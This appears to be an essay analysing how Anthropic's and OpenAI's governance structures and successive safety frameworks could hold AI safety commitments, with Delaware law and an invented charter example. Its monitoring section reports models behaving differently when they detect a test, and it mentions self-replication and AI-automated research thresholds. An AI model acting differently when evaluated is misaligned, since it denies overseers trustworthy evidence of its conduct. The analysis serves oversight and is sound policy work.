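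Anthropic argues in its filing that the founders can be trusted because they are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". They may well care more about safety than the average shareholder does. But each also has stock worth billions of dollars, and a trust is supposed to work regardless of how strong their convictions are. As long as the founders are good stewards, the Class F share protects the mission from investors and the trust has little to do. But if they change their minds, or if two of the last three do, only the trust can stop them.

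OpenAI's employees defeated their board in 2023 by threatening to leave. If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic's employees would not need to make such a threat, because they and the founders could vote to overrule the trust. The same rule also gives employees a power that OpenAI's staff never had, because founders who wanted to get rid of the trust would need their agreement. Many employees joined Anthropic because of its position on safety. They also own its stock, and a fight between the trust and the founders would probably hurt the share price.

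## Whether these structures can hold AI safety commitments in place

Anthropic described its charter purpose as "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit ..." both when it announced its trust in 2023 and in its 2026 registration statement. In those three years it published nine versions of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI's legal purpose has also stayed the same, while the company replaced its safety framework once and then began rewriting it again. Neither company had to amend its charter to make these changes.

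### Nine versions of Anthropic's policy

In September 2023 Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptably low. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still opened with that promise. The table summarises the revisions and Anthropic's reasons for them, drawing mainly on the changelog in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

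| Version | Main changes | Direction | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Full testing every six months instead of three; no fixed list of tests; models able to survive and copy themselves trigger more testing, not stronger safeguards; new threshold for models that speed up AI research | Mostly looser | Short deadlines led to rushed tests, and the science was too immature for fixed ones |
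| 2.1, March 2025 | New threshold for helping state weapons programmes; no more promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Mixed | Dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat levels |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Security standard no longer covers theft by sophisticated insiders | Looser | Few employees could steal a model, and theft was not the main danger |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Regular public risk reports and safety goals; no more unconditional promise to hold back without adequate safeguards | Mixed, but looser on the central promise | A developer that pauses alone may let careless rivals set the pace |
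| 3.1, April 2026 | Clearer threshold for AI research; statement that Anthropic may always choose to pause | Mostly clarification | Readers had found the wording ambiguous |
| 3.2, April 2026 | The trust can request outside reviews of risk reports, approves the reviewers and gets regular briefings | Tighter | None in the changelog |
| 3.3, May 2026 | New definition of the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons | Unclear | The new definition follows the threat more closely |
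| 3.4, July 2026 | AI research threshold not met if AI helps researchers but overall progress does not speed up; fully unredacted reports go to at least 200 employees instead of all cleared staff; redactions must be disclosed | Mixed | The threshold was hard to define, and some information was too sensitive to share widely |

Some of the loosening looks reasonable. Before version 2.0, Anthropic found that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had left some basic techniques out of others. It then doubled the interval between rounds. The delay was short and Anthropic disclosed it, although a company that extends a deadline after missing it may be making excuses. The timing of version 2.2 is harder to defend, because it narrowed the security standard eight days before Anthropic first applied that standard to a model, Claude Opus 4.

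Version 3.0 matters most because the policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit" to following the industry list on its own. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the research centre GovAI, concluded that honesty about constraints was better than retaining promises the company would not keep. It also raised the concern that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

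### OpenAI's framework

Under the trial version of its Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, OpenAI would not release a model that posed more than a "medium" risk after safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that the April 2025 revision allowed OpenAI to consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that if the company relaxed its requirements this way, it would first confirm that the risks had changed, say publicly that it was making the adjustment, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. OpenAI presented the revision as a sharper focus on the most serious risks, with stronger requirements for reducing them.

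Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, as revised in 2025, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects them, and the board's safety committee oversees those decisions. OpenAI does not seem to have disclosed who approved the revision.

On August 18, 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework again because its models were approaching the critical thresholds. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that much of the existing text dated from 2023. OpenAI's practice became stricter before the text changed. The company had paused two weeks of one kind of training and was keeping its largest planned run of that kind on hold. Two weeks after the announcement, still applying the old framework, it designated Astra as its first model to reach the critical threshold for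 cyber capabilities, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes stronger safeguards for releasing it.

However, OpenAI may have removed much of what its trial framework relied on without revising the text. The framework had given a dedicated preparedness team the work of testing models and forecasting risks. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) recounts a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

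### Who could have stopped the revisions

Anthropic's rule for changing its policy has been much the same since 2023. The chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, and the board approves it "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust can argue against a revision but has no vote on it. There is no public sign that the trust objected to any revision or that any director voted against one, but the minutes are private, so this is weak evidence that everyone agreed.

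The trust's influence over the board may have mattered anyway. Directors elected by the trust were not yet a majority when the board adopted version 3.0. They first became one on April 14, 2026, and version 3.2, which gave the trust its new powers over outside review, took effect fifteen days later. The timing suggests a connection, though Anthropic may have planned the change long before. By version 3.4, a resignation had reduced the trust's directors to half of the filled seats.

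Similarly, no public record shows the OpenAI Foundation or its safety committee opposing a revision of the framework. The two delays that the committee's chair described in court concerned particular models, not the framework's wording.

The missing objections are less surprising given what the locks protect. Anthropic's lock fixes a broad purpose and sets who chooses most of the directors, but those directors may rewrite the safety policy. They could have defended every revision in the table as "responsible development". Holding back a dangerous model is responsible, but Anthropic argued in version 3.0 that stopping while others continue could make the world less safe. Because the purpose can justify either course, a court cannot use it to determine which one the board had to take. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes the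 political scientist Sarah Kreps, who expects the real test to come when the public benefit becomes costly.

The policy does give the trust one strong power. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) explains that the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide whether a risk assessment is good enough to go ahead. But if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds little to risks other developers already create, both the board and the trust must approve the risk report. The trust therefore has a veto when competitive pressure is greatest. However, the veto is part of the policy, so the board could remove it after consulting the trustees.

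OpenAI's structure governs conduct more directly. Its safety committee can halt a release, and OpenAI cannot remove that power merely by editing the framework. But a weaker framework could still keep the committee from learning about some problems, because the committee relies on staff to report them, and staff use the framework to decide what counts as a problem.

Shareholders are unlikely to step in at Anthropic if the trustees neglect their job. Sharma reports that the trust agreement, which Anthropic has now filed, lets outside shareholders enforce its terms only if they have held at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year and keep them throughout the lawsuit. The 10% is calculated without the founders' special share. At the offer price, such a stake could cost about $100 billion. Amazon and Google own a lot of Anthropic's stock, but their shares carry no votes. The trustees, the company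 and the founders' company can also sue, but they are all parties to the arrangement that someone might need to challenge.

### A threshold met and a voluntary pause

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research covers AI systems that roughly double the pace of AI progress. On November 10, 2026, nine days before its shares began trading, the company reported that it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) notes that Anthropic based the decision on expected future models and its overall rate of progress, and did not think its newest released model had met the threshold.

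Version 2.2 required Anthropic to have safeguards in place before going further than a comparable threshold. Under version 3.4, the threshold leads to company plans, including far more thorough logging of AI development, ambitious security research and systematic tests of its models' behaviour. The more demanding measures, such as security against the strongest state attackers, are recommendations for the industry.

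Even the rule on outside review leaves room for argument. Anthropic must obtain such a review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a "highly capable" model, defined as one that crosses the threshold. But the policy also lets the company meet the threshold based on a forecast, even if none of its present models has crossed it. In that case, it is not obvious that the review rule applies yet. A gap like this can appear without anyone acting in bad faith.

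On November 30, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Anthropic's policy does not appear to have required this. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the pause in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He still considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, but argues that developers need to slow down enough to proceed safely.

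The pause is good evidence against the view that a listed AI company will never give up sales for safety. Outside criticism may have played a part. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a public statement, issued the day before the listing, that now has more than 1,000 signatories. But the pause depends on the people who announced it. Resuming releases in January would not breach Anthropic's charter and probably would not breach its policy.

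Amodei hopes to formalise Anthropic's voluntary steps over time. In October, the company had promised a framework on the pace of AI development by January 15, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). If the board can revise that framework as it revises the current policy, the framework will clarify Anthropic's intentions but won't make them harder to abandon.

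### Promises that can bind a Delaware board

Under Section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation law, the board manages the company unless the statute or the company's charter provides otherwise. A board can resolve never to weaken its safety policy, but the same board or a later one can reverse that resolution.

The Moelis litigation tested whether a company could get around this with a contract. The day before the investment bank Moelis & Company listed in 2014, it signed an agreement that required the board to get advance approval from its founder, Ken Moelis, for 18 kinds of decision, including large borrowings, the budget and the choice of senior officers. A pension fund that owned shares sued in 2023. In February 2024 Vice Chancellor Travis Laster held that these vetoes were invalid, because together they left the board unable to manage the company as Section 141(a) requires. He said Moelis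 could have obtained most of the same powers lawfully by putting them in the charter or in the terms of a special class of stock.

Many listed companies had similar agreements, and the legislature responded within months. Section 122(18), in force since August 2024, lets a company promise a current or prospective shareholder that it will not take certain actions, or will take them only with someone's approval. The company must receive something in return, though the board decides how much is enough. A promise is unenforceable if it conflicts with the charter or Delaware law would not have allowed it in the charter. The directors' fiduciary duties still apply.

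The new section did not apply to the Moelis case, which was already in court. In January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed Laster's ruling because the pension fund had sued too late. Since a charter could have contained the vetoes, the court treated the agreement as voidable rather than void from the start, which meant shareholders had to challenge it in time. The court did not need to decide whether Laster had been right about the vetoes.

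An AI developer could therefore sell one share to a safety charity and promise not to weaken its framework without the charity's consent. This would not need a shareholder vote, but the parties could cancel the agreement as easily as they made it. The statute also allows such vetoes whatever their purpose, so an investor could just as well obtain one over spending on safety research. The governance agreement that MPower's lenders negotiated shows how readily funders can obtain such rights.

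A company can also make the promise to a customer or supplier in a commercial contract. Sharma advises businesses that buy AI to negotiate for notice if promised protections materially change and, where feasible, a way to exit the contract. A large customer that could leave would have some leverage, but it would be protecting its own use of the model and might not care about risks to others.

A special share protects commitments more firmly because the holder's rights are in the charter. Anthropic and OpenAI both already have such a share, and either company could require the holder's consent before weakening its safety framework. To do this, Anthropic would have to change "in consultation with" to "with the consent of" and move the rule from its policy to its charter.

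The remaining option is a promise to a public authority, like the one OpenAI made to California's attorney general. The state's Senate Bill 53 goes further, because any large developer that breaks its own published framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. That is a small sum for companies of this size, and they can still revise their frameworks. They also publish separate documents for legal purposes. Anthropic addresses the bill's requirements outside its Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework that applies only the relevant parts of its preparedness rules. A promise that appears only in a company's voluntary policy may have no public enforcer.

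### One sentence in a charter

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have a specific limit on releasing models in its charter. OpenAI's rule that directors must consider only the mission on safety matters comes closest, but it governs how they reason, not what they may release. An invented example shows what a firmer limit would involve. Quillmere, an AI developer and Delaware PBC, has a founder who wants one safety rule to outlast her. She drafts this article for its charter:

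> The company shall not release a model that can significantly help an amateur make a biological weapon unless it runs a filter that blocks such help.

The article is stronger than a policy because the board cannot repeal it alone. But an investor who buys 51% of the votes can elect a new board and repeal the article. The founder therefore creates a single Class S share with no claim on profits, gives it to a biosecurity charity, and adds a provision that nobody may amend or repeal the article without the charity's consent.

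The investor next proposes to merge Quillmere into a shell company whose charter has no such article. The founder changes her wording to cover any step that removes or weakens the article, "whether by amendment, merger, consolidation, conversion or otherwise". But an AI company can evade the article more easily than most companies could, because its main product is a file. Quillmere could license the model to a sister company, which could then release it without a filter. The article must therefore also forbid transferring a model to anyone who has not accepted the same limit.

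The investor cannot change the text, so they replace the directors instead. The new directors appoint a head of testing who always finds that the model would be useless to an amateur. The founder has left this judgment to the people she wants to restrain, so she gives it to an outside evaluator whom the charity appoints. Section 102(d) of the Delaware law lets a charter provision depend on another person's determination if the charter clearly explains how that determination affects the provision. The evaluator should decide only narrow questions of fact, because under Section 141(a) people who take over the board's powers can also take on its duties, and few testing organisations would want that liability.

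The managers then look for loopholes in the wording. They give 40,000 "selected partners" access and deny that this is a release. They also run a filter that catches one dangerous request in ten. The founder redefines release as giving access to anyone outside the company, and requires the filter to meet the evaluator's published standard. She considers requiring in the charter that the filter block a fixed share of test attacks, such as 99%, but attackers improve, and a filter that stops 99% of last year's attacks may be of little use.

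Finally, Quillmere could ignore the article and wait to see if anybody sues. Section 124 helps here. It lets any shareholder ask a court to stop the company from doing something its charter gives it no power to do, and it gives the state attorney general a similar right. The 2% threshold for suing over a PBC's balancing duty should not apply, because the complaint is about the company's powers and not about how directors weighed competing interests. But a lawsuit takes weeks and a release takes minutes. The founder makes the evaluator's written certificate a condition of release, so that Quillmere has to show in advance that it has complied. She also names the charity as entitled to sue at the company's expense, a right that Ben & Jerry's independent directors lacked when they tried to enforce the social mission. The article now reads:

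> The company has no power to give anyone outside it access to a model, or to transfer a model to anyone not bound by this article, unless the Evaluator has certified in the past 90 days that the model cannot significantly help an amateur make a biological weapon or that the model's filter meets the Evaluator's published standard. Nobody may remove or weaken this article, whether by amendment, merger, consolidation, conversion or otherwise, without the consent of the Class S holder. The Class S holder appoints the Evaluator and may sue to enforce this article at the company's expense.

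A court would probably find parts of the article open to dispute, and a practising lawyer would want several pages of definitions. Its larger weakness is that it does not cover internal use or cyberattacks, so it would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened during internal testing. Extending it to internal use would burden the company much more, because the evaluator would have a say in daily research. The charity, like MPower's directors, could also still give way to a lender if the company were short of cash.

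### Early thresholds may be wrong

Developers have good reason to hesitate over such a clause, because nobody yet knows how to define the dangers well. In 2023 Anthropic treated a model's ability to survive and replicate autonomously as a reason for stronger safeguards. A year later it concluded that models at the level it had chosen did not need those safeguards. It has repeatedly redefined its threshold for AI research since 2024 and admits that this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". If its charter had frozen the 2023 policy, the company would have had to spend time on rules it no longer believed in, possibly instead of developing better ones.

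A consent right is less rigid than a frozen text, because the holder can agree to a sensible change. But the holder might also refuse one, since delay does it no harm. One compromise would be to let the company tighten its framework freely and require consent only for loosening it. Someone would then have to decide whether each change tightened or loosened the framework, and the table above shows how often one revision does both. Under a simpler rule, the company would publish every change 60 days before it took effect, and the holder could object within that time.

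Making a policy too easy to revise weakens the incentive to develop safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR in 2023 on the idea behind these policies and later joined Anthropic, explains in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that one aim was to make developers work urgently on safeguards. If a company cannot train its next model until a safeguard is ready, its engineers have a strong reason to finish the safeguard, but they have less reason if they expect the board to drop the condition when the deadline comes.

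### Rivals without the same limit

Anthropic gave up its unconditional promise because of competition. If one developer stops and the others continue, customers and researchers may move to the least careful company, and the one that stopped loses its influence over the industry. Kreps raises the possibility that competition from openly available Chinese models will lead American developers to reconsider their guardrails. A charter limit makes this problem worse for the company that adopts it, because the company cannot respond quickly.

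Anthropic makes some of its promises conditional. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all the relevant competitors have strong safety measures, it will match or exceed them, delaying if necessary. These conditions remove much of the competitive disadvantage of keeping the promises, but Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether they apply. It also makes that judgment itself, while competing with the companies it is judging, though a charter could give the decision to an evaluator instead.

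The objection is much stronger for some safeguards than for others. A filter against biological weapons uses computing power and annoys some legitimate researchers, but a company can probably keep one even if its rivals don't. A company that stopped development for a year could lose its position in the industry. Charter limits therefore suit safeguards that a company can maintain alone, while long pauses need rules that bind everyone. Amodei proposes legislation for this reason, including speed limits to prevent AI systems from fully taking over their own improvement.

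After OpenAI's board crisis in 2023, Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School doubted more generally that unusual governance at OpenAI or Anthropic could overcome the profit motive. He and Lucian Bebchuk had argued in *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (2020) that corporate leaders have little incentive to protect other groups at shareholders' expense. In *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure, November 10* (2026), Frazier discussed with him what would make safety precautions last when they conflict sharply with profit.

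Anthropic's design addresses part of this argument, since most of its directors do not depend on shareholders for their seats. It does not change the incentives of the founders and employees, who own stock and make most decisions before a director hears of them. A limit like Quillmere's might help with that, because it relies on an evaluator refusing a certificate rather than on managers wanting the right outcome.

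### What trustees and directors can find out

A veto is of little use if its holders do not know when to use it. Trustees and outside directors work part-time and learn about models mainly from the company's staff. Gadinis (2026) credits Anthropic with leading the industry in writing rules and clearly explaining how it applies them, but considers it vulnerable on monitoring. He notes that insiders at Enron, Lehman Brothers and FTX knew about the problems well before outsiders did. AI adds further difficulties. Anthropic has warned investors that its models have behaved differently when they detected a test, that its monitoring does not cover every deployment, and that it may lose sight of its own processes as Claude writes most of its code. Gadinis proposes an independent evaluator as a remedy.

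METR's review of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows what outside access can add. Zinner reports that METR read the unredacted version and thought the public one understated how much AI progress had accelerated. METR calculated from the private figures that progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.97, just short of the doubling that defines the threshold, while the public report put it at "less than a factor of 2". Both statements are accurate, but they would give a trustee quite different impressions. METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by mid-July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations thought it probably had not.

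The review was also limited because Anthropic's redactions prevented METR from passing on some material, including forecasts for future models, and the company based its November decision on forecasts. Anthropic said it was protecting confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That is a reasonable ground for keeping the forecasts from the public, but not from the trustees, who could read them in confidence.

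Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who have access similar to an employee's. The arrangement is voluntary, so the company could presumably end it if the evaluators became inconvenient. The trust already approves the outside reviewers of risk reports, but only because the policy gives it that right. Anthropic could put the right in its charter, extend it to cover the embedded evaluators, and let the evaluators report directly to the trustees. These changes would not freeze any threshold or block any release, so the usual objections to binding a developer would hardly apply.
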